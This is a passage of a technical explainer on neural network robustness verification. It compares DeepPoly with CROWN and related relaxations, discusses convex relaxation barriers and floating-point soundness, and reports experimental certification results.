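DeepPoly has the same weaknesses as CROWN, which uses the same backward procedure. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the two "mathematically identical". This is true for ReLU networks as long as both start from the same input region and choose the same lower lines. They nearly always do, because CROWN, like DeepPoly, picks the lower line that gives the relaxation the smaller area.

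The exception is a tie between the two areas, where DeepPoly takes $\lambda = 0$. Every unstable ReLU in the running example is a tie, and the proof depends on how the verifier breaks it. With $\lambda = 1$ instead, the lower bound on $x_7$ becomes

$$x_5 + x_6 \ge x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1 \ge -2.$$

The ReLU on $x_7$ now has the input range $[-2, 3]$, so it is unstable. The area rule gives it the lower line $x_9 \ge x_7$, so the lower bound on the margin $x_9 + 1$ is $-1$ and the proof fails. Exact ties are rare with real weights.

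For sigmoid and tanh on an input range that contains zero, DeepPoly uses lines with the smaller of the two endpoint slopes, while CROWN uses tangents. For the sigmoid on $[-1, 2]$, CROWN's upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it further right. At $x = 0$, where the sigmoid is 0.5, CROWN's line is at 0.505 and DeepPoly's is at 0.671. At $x = 2$, however, CROWN's line is at 0.976, while DeepPoly's is exact at 0.881. CROWN also covers arctan and can use quadratic bounds instead of lines.

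Several other methods for ReLU networks differ from these two mainly in the lower constraint. Salman and colleagues derived most of them from a single algorithm:

| Lower constraint on an unstable ReLU | Methods |
|---|---|
| One line, parallel to the upper line | Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify |
| One line, slope 0 or 1 | CROWN, DeepPoly |
| One line, any slope from 0 to 1 | Wong and Kolter's dual method, α-CROWN |
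| Both $0$ and $x_j$ | Triangle relaxation |

Wong and Kolter derived the same backward pass by writing verification as an optimisation problem and bounding its dual, a second problem in which any feasible solution gives a valid bound on the first.

### The single-neuron barrier

In 2019 Salman and colleagues studied how tight the bounds from any method in this family could be. These methods replace each activation function with a convex region, and the triangle is the smallest such region for a single ReLU. The tightest possible bounds therefore come from solving linear programs that use the triangle for every ReLU, including when computing the ranges of the hidden neurons. They also proved that solving the dual problem instead can't give tighter bounds, and they called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

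They computed the limit to find out how much it matters in practice, solving linear programs for every hidden neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's fast method, the PGD adversarial attack, and an exact solver limited to an hour per problem.

One experiment looked for the largest radius without adversarial examples around each of ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. On MNIST, the smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for ordinary networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples. The ratio there was below 1.5 for networks trained to have good certified bounds. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. The true radius lies between the certified radius and the one PGD found, so these ratios may overstate how loose the bounds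 are.

The exact solver gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows the robust error of a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, meaning the share of test images that the network gets wrong somewhere in the box. The last two columns are upper bounds on it:

| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
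| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certified bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

(The exact solver ran out of time on some images in the first two rows, so it gives a range.)

In the first row, the linear programs proved 3.36 percentage points more of the test images robust than the fast method did, but at least another 4.26 points were robust and still unprovable. In the second row, the corresponding numbers are 9.75 and 27.22. So for these networks, bounding each ReLU separately left more robust images unproven than the fast method's shortcuts did. Salman and colleagues didn't run DeepPoly in this experiment, but it can't prove more images robust than the triangle column shows, because its constraints allow every point that the triangles allow.

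The gap depends heavily on the network. In the third row, where the network was trained for certified bounds, the best triangle bound was less than three points from the true value, and the fast method's bound was less than four points from it.

### Measuring the gap on one network

A verifier can estimate the error in a bound with little computation by running the network at an input where the final linear expression reaches that bound. The upper bound on $x_{13}$ is 4, and the network's actual margin at such an input is 3, so the true maximum lies between 3 and 4.

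If the two numbers are equal, the bound is exact. This can happen even when some ReLUs are unstable, as with the lower bound of 1 on the margin.

Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, added this difference to the training objective so that the network learned weights that give tight bounds. Comparing the hidden neurons' values as well worked better, since two outputs can be close even when the relaxation's hidden values include some that no ReLU could output, such as negative numbers. The extra terms raised the share of certifiable images in all their experiments.

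No fast method can have a small gap on every network unless P = NP. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the size of the smallest adversarial change, measured by the sum of the changes to all inputs, to within a factor that grows logarithmically with the size of the problem.

### Which functions allow exact bounds?

If training can tighten the bounds, perhaps the right weights could remove the gap completely. Baader and colleagues studied this question for piecewise linear functions, which are exactly the functions that ReLU networks compute. They ask whether some network computes a given function and has exact bounds on every input box. For functions of one input, they found:

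| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly with $\lambda$ always 0, or always 1 | yes | yes | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | unknown |
| All ReLUs of a layer together | yes | yes | yes |

An older result by Mirman and colleagues shows that no ReLU network for the convex function $|x|$ has exact interval bounds. For the obvious network, $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, interval analysis gives $[0, 2]$ on $[-1, 1]$, because it allows both ReLUs to be 1 at once. With $\lambda = 0$, DeepPoly's upper lines add up to $0.5(x + 1) + 0.5(-x + 1) = 1$ and its lower lines to 0, which gives the exact range $[0, 1]$.

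The bounds also depend on how the network computes the function. The network $-x + 2\max(0, x)$ also computes $|x|$, but with $\lambda = 0$ its lower bound on $[-1, 1]$ is $-1$. The triangle relaxation is exact for both networks. For a convex function with $k$ corners, each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its corner, so there are $2^k$ networks of this kind. Baader and colleagues proved that the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while DeepPoly with $\lambda = 0$ is exact for only one.

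These theorems are about versions of DeepPoly that always use the same lower line, and they don't carry over to the original area rule. One counterexample is $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ on $[-1, 2]$. The first ReLU's input has the range $[-1, 2]$, so its lower line under the area rule is $x$. The second ReLU's input has the range $[-2, 1]$, so its lower line is 0. The lower bound on the sum is then the minimum of $x$, which is $-1$. Using 0 for both ReLUs would give the exact bound, 0, and so would using the sloped line for both, since $x + (-x) = 0$.

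With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on very simple functions. The maximum of two numbers is $\max(x, y) = y + \max(0, x - y)$. On $[0, 1]^2$, the upper line for the ReLU gives

$$y + 0.5(x - y + 1) = 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5 \le 1.5,$$

although the maximum is never more than 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box. The idea is to zoom in on a point of the diagonal $x = y$ where each ReLU in the network either doesn't switch at all or switches exactly on the diagonal. In a small enough box around that point, the whole network can't have tighter bounds than a formula with a single ReLU, and the only such formula is the one above.

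This is surprising because the exact range is easy to find. The maximum never decreases as its inputs grow, so evaluating it at two corners of the box is enough. DeepPoly's max-pooling rule does get the exact range $[0, 1]$ here, because it treats the maximum as one operation instead of building it from ReLUs.

### Joint constraints have a barrier too

Relaxing several ReLUs together fixes the loose bound in this example. The triangle relaxation uses only the fact that $x - y$ lies in $[-1, 1]$. A multi-neuron relaxation can also use $x - y \le 1 - y$, which follows from $x \le 1$. The ReLU is then at most $1 - y$, and the output is at most $y + (1 - y) = 1$.

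It would be natural to hope that a large enough group of neurons always gives exact bounds. Mao and colleagues proved that it doesn't, even if the verifier computes the smallest convex set for a whole layer at a time. A small network shows why. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, and let the first layer compute

$$u_1 = \max(0, x + 1), \qquad u_2 = \max(0, x).$$

As $x$ increases, the point $(u_1, u_2)$ moves in a straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, then turns and moves to $(2, 1)$. Let the rest of the network compute

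$$2|u_1 - 1| + 2|u_2 - 0.5|.$$

The output is at least 1 everywhere on this path. But a convex set that contains both ends also contains their midpoint, $(1, 0.5)$, where the output is 0, so the verifier can't prove a lower bound above 0. We can make the error as large as we like by scaling up the output weights.

The single-neuron barrier also applies to relaxations whose constraints span several layers. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two halves of the network are too far apart for any one constraint to connect them. This works against every relaxation whose constraints each span at most a fixed fraction of the network's layers, for any fraction below 1. A similar result holds for sigmoid and tanh. The name "single-neuron barrier" is therefore misleading, and they propose "universal convex barrier" instead. They also formalised all their proofs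 in the proof checker Lean.

They also prove that for any network and any input region, an equivalent network exists on which the layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. The construction adds a few ReLUs at the end that clip the output to its true range, so a verifier would have to know that range already to use it.

Even intervals can match this theorem, because it fixes one region in advance. Mao and colleagues say that single-neuron relaxations can't match it, but the result they cite, by Baader and colleagues, requires exact bounds on every box. If the output $z$ has true range $[m, M]$ on the fixed region, the expression $M - \max(0, M - z)$ caps it at $M$, and a second ReLU keeps it from falling below $m$. For $y + \max(0, x - y)$ on $[0, 1]^2$, intervals give $[0, 2]$ before the cap and the exact $[0, 1]$ after it. On the smaller box $[0, 0.5]^2$, the same capped network still gets an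 upper bound of 1, although the true maximum is 0.5. The joint relaxation of the original formula is exact on both boxes, so this example, unlike the clipping theorem, does separate the two kinds of relaxation.

### What tighter methods change

Tuning the slopes can recover the precision DeepPoly loses by dropping a lower constraint, but it can't lower the bound of 3 on $x_7$, which depends only on the upper lines.

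Joint constraints can lower it to 2, but DeepPoly's abstract element cannot store a bound on $x_5 + x_6$. The verifier has to find good weights for the extra constraints, either by solving a linear program or by another method. Even the triangle relaxation is slow with a general solver. Zhu and colleagues report earlier measurements in which it was 34 to 1,523 times slower than Fast-Lin.

Splitting the problem into cases can remove both losses, because a ReLU is linear once the verifier fixes the sign of its input. It may take several splits before anything improves. For $x_7$, suppose the verifier first splits on the sign of $x_3$. In the case $x_3 \ge 0$, the bound is

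$$x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3,$$

which is no better than before. Splitting that case again on the sign of $x_4$ brings the bound down to the exact value, 2.

Mao and colleagues show that, for the maximum of $d$ inputs computed by comparing them one after another, DeepPoly needs to split the problem into $2^{d-1}$ cases to guarantee the exact range. The best layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splitting. A verifier that only has to prove an inequality can often stop earlier. They also prove that replacing a single-neuron relaxation with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never increases the worst-case number of cases, although each case takes much more computation.

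## Do the guarantees survive floating-point arithmetic?

The soundness proofs assume exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so they round after almost every operation. Single precision (32 bits), the usual default in machine learning software, keeps about seven decimal digits, and double precision (64 bits) keeps about sixteen.

Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding can break a proof in two places. The verifier rounds while it computes its bounds, so a bound may be slightly too tight. The network also rounds when it runs, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the real-valued function that the proof is about.

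*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives an example of a verifier's own rounding making its result wrong. An earlier certifier computed how fast a network's margin could change as the input changed. For a network with extremely small weights, rounding made this rate exactly 0. A rate of 0 would mean that the network is robust at any radius, but its class changes at the input 0.

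### How the order of additions changes a sum

Single precision can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is $2^{24}$. Just above that, it can store only the even ones. Consider

$$16{,}777{,}216 + 1 - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

Working from left to right, the computer first adds to get 16,777,217, which it can't store. The standard rule for ties rounds this to 16,777,216, and the subtraction then gives 0. If the computer subtracts the large numbers first and then adds the 1, it gets the correct answer, 1.

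A neuron's weighted sum can have thousands of terms, and the software decides the order in which they are added. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that fast convolution algorithms, such as Winograd's, give different outputs from the direct method. According to *TAO* (2025), scheduling and merging several operations into one can also change the result. So one set of weights can correspond to many slightly different deployed networks.

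### Interval coefficients

DeepPoly deals with the verifier's rounding by replacing each number in a symbolic constraint with an interval. A constraint then has the form

$$[v^-, v^+] + \sum_{j<i} [w_j^-, w_j^+]\,x_j.$$

When the verifier adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides intervals, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact result. To apply a lower constraint, it takes the lowest value the expression allows, and for an upper constraint it takes the highest.

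For example, suppose that the computer keeps three significant decimal digits, and take an unstable ReLU with input in $[-1, 2]$. The upper line is $\tfrac23 x_j + \tfrac23$, and $\tfrac23$ has no exact three-digit form. DeepPoly stores

$$x_i \le [0.666, 0.667]\,x_j + [0.666, 0.667].$$

The lower line needs no such care, because its slope is exactly 0 or 1.

At $x_j = 2$ the product rounds up to 1.34, and adding 0.667 gives 2.01 after rounding up again. Singh and colleagues still store $u_i = 2$, so the symbolic constraint allows a value outside the concrete bounds and the domain invariant fails by 0.01. In double precision the excess would be around $10^{-16}$. The excess is harmless under the later definition of soundness, which uses all four bounds, because a real ReLU never returns more than its largest input here. The paper gives the floating-point rules but does not repeat the proofs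 for them.

### A third case in back-substitution

With exact coefficients, the sign of $w_j$ tells the verifier whether to use $L_j$ or $U_j$. An interval coefficient can contain both signs. To compute a lower bound, the verifier therefore replaces the term $[w_j^-, w_j^+]\,x_j$ as follows:

- If $w_j^- \ge 0$, it uses $[w_j^-, w_j^+]\,L_j$.
- If $w_j^+ \le 0$, it uses $[w_j^-, w_j^+]\,U_j$.
- Otherwise, it uses the lowest value of $[w_j^-, w_j^+] \cdot [l_j, u_j]$, which is a constant.

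For an upper bound, the analysis swaps $L_j$ with $U_j$ and takes the highest value in the last case. When only a constant interval is left, its lower end becomes $l_i$ or, for an upper bound, its upper end becomes $u_i$.

The last case often comes from a cancellation. In the running example, the coefficients of $x_{10}$ in the margin cancel exactly because they are whole numbers. With rounded weights, a coefficient that should be zero might come out as $[-0.001, 0.001]$. Neither $L_{10}$ nor $U_{10}$ is a sound substitute for $x_{10}$ across that whole interval. The stored range of $x_{10}$ is $[0, 2]$, so the product lies in $[-0.002, 0.002]$, and the verifier adds $-0.002$ to the constant. This ends back-substitution through $x_{10}$, but loses very little precision because the coefficient is so small.

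### The extra check for sigmoid and tanh

Here the verifier also needs intervals for the function's values and slopes at both ends of the input range. The chord is the difficult part because its slope on a narrow input range is the ratio of two differences between nearly equal numbers.

With three digits again, the sigmoid on $[-1, -0.99]$ has a value in $[0.268, 0.269]$ at the left end and in $[0.270, 0.271]$ at the right end. The difference is in $[0.001, 0.003]$, so the slope is in $[0.1, 0.3]$. The true slope is about 0.197. The chord is the upper constraint on this range, and a line from the left end with a slope of 0.1 would drop below the curve.

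Singh and colleagues report that the computed line often crosses the curve when perturbations are small. The verifier checks for this and, if it happens, replaces the linear constraints with a box bounded by the constants $g(l)$, rounded down, and $g(u)$, rounded up. The box loses the dependence on $x_j$, but it is small because the range is narrow.

### Which network do the bounds describe?

Rounding outwards means that the verifier's own errors can only loosen the bounds. The bounds are then valid for the real-valued network, meaning the stored weights combined in exact arithmetic. This doesn't make them valid for the deployed network. Take two affine neurons,

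$$x_2 \leftarrow x_1 + 1, \qquad x_3 \leftarrow x_2 - 16{,}777{,}216,$$

with $x_1$ fixed at 16,777,216. Back-substitution combines the constants into $-16{,}777{,}215$, which single precision can store, and gets exactly 1 for $x_3$. The network itself, running in single precision, rounds $x_2$ to 16,777,216 and returns 0. Every step of the verifier was correct, and the deployed output is still outside the bounds.

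The published affine rule causes this because it treats $x_2$ as exactly $x_1 + 1$ and ignores the rounding error in computing it. Taken literally, the back-substitution formulas prove only the claim about the real-valued network, though Singh and colleagues suggest the stronger claim by defining the concretization over floating-point values and describing DeepPoly as sound for floating-point arithmetic.

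ETH Zurich's SRI Lab distributes DeepPoly in ERAN, a collection of verifiers that also includes GPUPoly, the GPU version by Müller and colleagues. Murray counts ERAN's DeepPoly among the few verifiers that are sound for a network's floating-point execution, and describes how it adds to those formulas an allowance for rounding on each product in the analysis. In the example above, an allowance of one part in $2^{24}$ on the term in $x_1$ would widen the range from $[1, 1]$ to $[0, 2]$, which includes the deployed output. The allowance has to match the network's precision, and one meant for double precision would be far too small here.

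Müller and colleagues make the strongest claim. They want GPUPoly's bounds to contain every result possible under any rounding mode and any order of operations. GPUPoly uses interval coefficients and moves the terms of every sum outwards to the next representable number. This doubles the memory use, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out the standard matrix libraries.

One such step per term isn't always enough. If you start with 16,777,216, add 1 ten times, and then subtract 16,777,216, single precision loses every addition and returns 0 instead of 10. Moving each of the twelve terms down by one representable number lowers the exact total by only slightly more than 3, so a verifier that cancelled the large numbers first would get a lower bound of almost 7, which is above the computed result of 0. Whether GPUPoly covers sums like this depends on how it applies the widening,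 and the paper refers to earlier work by Miné for those details.

Two of ERAN's methods, RefineZono and RefinePoly, tighten the bounds with a general-purpose solver, which the SRI Lab excludes from its claim of floating-point soundness.

Most other verifiers use ordinary rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and several more as assuming real arithmetic in both the network and their own computation. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also describe a significant gap between soundness in theory and in implementation. These tools implement methods proven sound, but their numerical output isn't strictly a proof, even about the real-valued network.

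### Attacks on verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, used the verifier to find the point in the box that came nearest to being misclassified, then made tiny random changes around that point until rounding errors changed the network's classification.

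They tried this on 64 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), with five ways of computing the convolutions. Of the 320 combinations of image and method, 82 gave a false proof. The Winograd algorithm, which has larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of them.

DeepPoly wasn't among the verifiers they tested, but CROWN was, and on ReLU networks it computes nearly the same bounds. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened versions. The darkened images have almost no margin, and CROWN's bounds were too loose to prove them robust, by much more than the rounding error. Loose bounds therefore give an incomplete verifier some accidental protection against rounding error.

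That protection disappears if the attacker also chooses the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network in which every hidden ReLU is stable, so CROWN's relaxation adds no error. In exact arithmetic, the last ReLU always outputs 0, below the other class's constant score of $10^{-7}$. When the network runs, rounding errors can push the ReLU's output above that constant and change the predicted class. They found such inputs for all five ways of computing the convolution. Multiplying the outputs by $10^7$ and capping them would make the scores look normal.

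Murray found that exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't prevent false proofs. Murray tested the formally verified certifier mentioned earlier, which computes with exact fractions. On ordinary MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks, false proofs existed, but only at radii of about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, the search found none around any certified test image.

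Murray then altered the MNIST network with the same trick as in the sum above, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but for 24 of these, Murray found a nearby image that the network put in a different class. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false proofs.

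Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, whose work Murray summarises, planted backdoors that need no unusual input and switch on when the network runs with a particular order of additions or a particular precision. The defence in DeepPoly's published formulas doesn't stop these backdoors, because it controls only the verifier's arithmetic.

So rounding is unlikely to make a proof false at a useful radius if the network was trained in good faith. But a proof in real arithmetic gives no protection against someone who has built the weights to exploit rounding.

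### What it costs to cover the deployed network

GPUPoly can run its analysis in either precision. Murray compared the two on five fully connected image classifiers. EMNIST, the source of the last two, extends MNIST to letters. The table shows the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust:

| Network | Double precision | Single, generous version | Single, as distributed |
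|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

Allowing for rounding lost no proofs in double precision, but in single precision GPUPoly proved almost nothing on four of the five networks. The middle column comes from a version that Murray modified to do its own arithmetic in double precision and allow for single-precision rounding only in the products. This version doesn't account for all the rounding, so it isn't sound, and a sound version would probably prove less. Murray attributes the losses to the way the allowances on individual products build up through the layers.

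The double-precision proofs are the useful ones, but they cover a network that runs in double precision, and networks usually run in single precision.

Murray's own certifier avoids most of this loss by bounding the network's total rounding error separately and subtracting it from the margin. In its most precise mode, it kept at least 98.3% of its real-arithmetic results on four of the networks, and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. So far it handles only fully connected ReLU networks and can't certify $L_\infty$ balls. The same idea could work with DeepPoly's bounds. If rounding moves each output by at most $\delta$ anywhere in the box, a real-valued margin above $2\delta$ is enough, but it is hard to prove a small $\delta$ for the whole box.

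Jia and Rinard argue that a simpler fix, verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary or demanding a slightly larger margin, gives no guarantee because an attacker can scale up the errors as well. They recommend stating which implementations a verifier's proofs cover, since switching to Winograd convolution or lower-precision hardware can invalidate a proof that allowed for rounding in ordinary sums.

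They also suggest restricting the numbers a network uses so that rounding errors can be removed. For example, if every correct sum is a multiple of 0.01 and the computed sum is always within 0.005 of it, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact answer. The deployed network then matches the real-valued one, whatever the order of additions. The network must be designed to work with such coarse numbers.

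Other remedies determine exactly how the arithmetic is carried out. Some libraries always add in the same order, though *TAO* notes that they run slower and take more engineering effort, and the tool FPRev can work out which order existing software uses. Another option is to write the network as a C program and verify that program, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* takes this approach because ONNX, the common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail about how to carry out the arithmetic. According to Murray, the benchmark for such program verifiers includes networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of its problems.

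## How much has DeepPoly certified in experiments?

In the 2019 paper, Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to prove local robustness on networks with up to 88,500 hidden units. They took the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept only those the network classified correctly. The results below are percentages of those images, so one percentage point is roughly one image.

The smallest of the 13 architectures had 610 hidden units. Some networks were trained normally, and others were trained with one of two defences, PGD or DiffAI. PGD training includes adversarial examples in the training data. DiffAI computes abstract bounds during training and adjusts the weights to improve them.

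### Fully connected networks

The first experiment compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on the smallest MNIST network. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most properties. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved exactly the same properties, as theory predicts, and AI2 was by far the slowest and least precise. The comparison didn't include CROWN, which computes nearly the same bounds as DeepPoly on ReLU networks, so it shows that this kind of bound beat older kinds but not that DeepPoly beat every method of its time.

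The remaining experiments compared DeepPoly with DeepZ alone. These are the percentages of images proved robust on fully connected networks:

| Network | Hidden units | $\varepsilon$ | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46 | 69 |
| MNIST, FFNNBig | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58 | 79 |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23 | 80 |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNSmall | 610 | 0.001 | 42 | 65 |
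| CIFAR-10, FFNNMed | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10, FFNNBig | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64 | 84 |

DeepPoly was also faster than DeepZ on all of these networks, by up to seven times on the smallest CIFAR-10 one.

Part of DeepPoly's advantage compounds from layer to layer, because tighter ranges leave fewer unstable ReLUs to loosen the ranges that follow. Singh and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in two of the MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly than with DeepZ.

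The gap between DeepPoly and zonotopes is widest for sigmoid and tanh. When a neuron's input range contains zero, DeepPoly's two lines are parallel, so a zonotope could use them too. When the range excludes zero, DeepPoly can use the chord on one side of the curve and a flatter line on the other, which a zonotope can't. Small input boxes produce many such ranges, so this probably explains much of the difference, though the paper doesn't break the results down that way.

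The radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.001 is a quarter of one step, so the only ordinary image file in that box is the original. Results at this radius are useful for comparing verifiers but have little bearing on attacks that alter image files.

The evaluation compared verifiers with each other and not with an attack, so the percentages don't show how many of the unproved images were really robust. (Salman and colleagues later studied that question for related methods, in the experiments that took 22 CPU-years.)

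### Convolutional networks

On convolutional networks DeepPoly's lead was smaller, and it was slower than DeepZ. All the networks in this table had DiffAI training:

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
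| MNIST, ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly took three to ten times as long as DeepZ on convolutional networks. Singh and colleagues explain that a convolutional neuron depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer, and that DeepZ's implementation exploited this sparsity better.

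DeepZ was slightly more precise than DeepPoly in some of these experiments, although *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* states that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors. On ConvBig at a radius of 0.2, DeepZ proved 79% and DeepPoly 78%. DeepZ was also slightly ahead on the small DiffAI-trained MNIST network at radii up to 0.10, but DeepPoly led by 70% to 53% at 0.12. On the small CIFAR-10 network, DeepZ was slightly ahead at 0.008 and DeepPoly was ahead at 0.012.

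All three exceptions are networks trained with DiffAI, which uses zonotopes to compute its bounds. That may have produced weights that suit DeepZ. The paper doesn't test this, and a one-point lead amounts to only about one image.

How a network was trained can matter more than the choice between these two verifiers. On the small convolutional networks, both verifiers proved the most images robust after DiffAI training and fewer after ordinary training.

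### A proof about rotations

Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotation, which goes beyond a single $L_\infty$ ball. They let every pixel in one MNIST image of a 3 change by up to 0.001, and then let the image rotate by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. They proved that the 610-unit network classifies every resulting image as a 3, and describe this as the first such proof for rotations with interpolation.

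Interpolation is necessary because the pixels of a rotated image don't line up with the original grid. The rotation algorithm computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. The angle can vary continuously, so nobody can test every rotated image.

DeepPoly needs a box of inputs to start from. To get one, the method runs the rotation algorithm on intervals instead of numbers, with an interval for the angle as well as for each pixel, and this gives a lower and an upper bound for every pixel of the rotated image. DeepPoly then analyses the network on that box. Here are the four attempts:

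| Boxes given to DeepPoly | Angle intervals per box | Time to compute boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | no |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | no |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | no |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | yes |

In the second attempt, the method computed pixel ranges for 10,000 narrow angle intervals and took the smallest box that contained all the results. The range of each pixel was fairly accurate, but the proof still failed. A box lets every pixel vary independently, so it includes images in which some pixels come from the 3 rotated by −45 degrees and others from the 3 rotated by 65 degrees. No rotation produces such an image, and the network may well not classify it as a 3.

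The remedy is to use many boxes that each cover a small turn. With 220 boxes, each covers half a degree, which leaves little room for combining pixel values from different angles. But a single interval analysis of the rotation algorithm over half a degree still gave some pixels much wider ranges than they really have. Dividing each half degree into 300 parts fixed that. The final proof needed 66,000 short interval analyses and 220 runs of DeepPoly, and took eight minutes.

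The published result is for one image on the smallest network, so it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

### Networks with millions of neurons

Since 2019 DeepPoly has become much faster. In November 2026 Singh and colleagues published Scepter, the system mentioned earlier that works out the pattern of zeros once for each architecture. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, Scepter ran DeepPoly on two networks far larger than any in the original paper:

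| Network | Images | Neurons | $\varepsilon$ | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 2.94 million | 0.00004 | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 13.6 million | 0.000075 | 909 s |

None of the other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison finished either network within the 1,000-second limit and the available memory. The largest network any of them finished was a ResNet34 with 968,000 neurons, which took GPUPoly 492 seconds and Scepter 45 seconds.

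When DeepPoly finishes, it has returned bounds on the outputs, but those bounds may be too loose to prove robustness. For these two networks, the evaluation reports running times but not how many images DeepPoly proved robust. Singh and colleagues do write that Scepter "certifies both" when they compare it with α,β-CROWN, which ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. But they give no count or margin to show that "certifies" means more than that the analysis finished.

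Even a successful proof would cover very little, because the radius is about a hundredth of one brightness step for ResNet50 and about a fiftieth for VGG-16.

The timings overturn one result from 2019, when DeepPoly took about eight times as long as DeepZ on the CIFAR-10 version of ConvBig. With Scepter, DeepPoly takes 16 milliseconds per image and DeepZ takes 22. DeepZ also failed to finish on ResNet34, ResNet50 and VGG-16. So DeepPoly's slowness on convolutional networks came from its implementation, not from the domain itself.

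Scepter also ran BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly that first uses intervals to find stable ReLUs and then substitutes back only for the rest. The time saved depends on how the network was trained. BoxPoly cut the time from 8 seconds to 0.15 on a ResNet18 trained with DiffAI, but only from 8.4 seconds to 5 on a ResNet18 trained with PGD, even though the radius was 25 times smaller for the second network. Intervals evidently showed far fewer of that network's ReLUs to be stable.

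### Proofs by splitting the input

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues did count solved problems. They combined DeepPoly with repeated splitting of the input box and ran the same search twice, computing DeepPoly's bounds once with Scepter and once with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN.

The first set of problems had 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, with a limit of 25 seconds for each property. With Scepter, the search solved all 80 within 19 seconds. With auto_LiRPA, it solved 12 and ran out of time on the other 68, all of which Scepter proved. Scepter was about six times as fast on the 12 that both solved, so a moderate gain in speed led to many more proofs within the time limit.

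The second set had 36 problems about safety certificates for nine control systems. Scepter found counterexamples for 18, proved 15 and ran out of time on three. With auto_LiRPA, the search also found counterexamples for 18 and proved 14.

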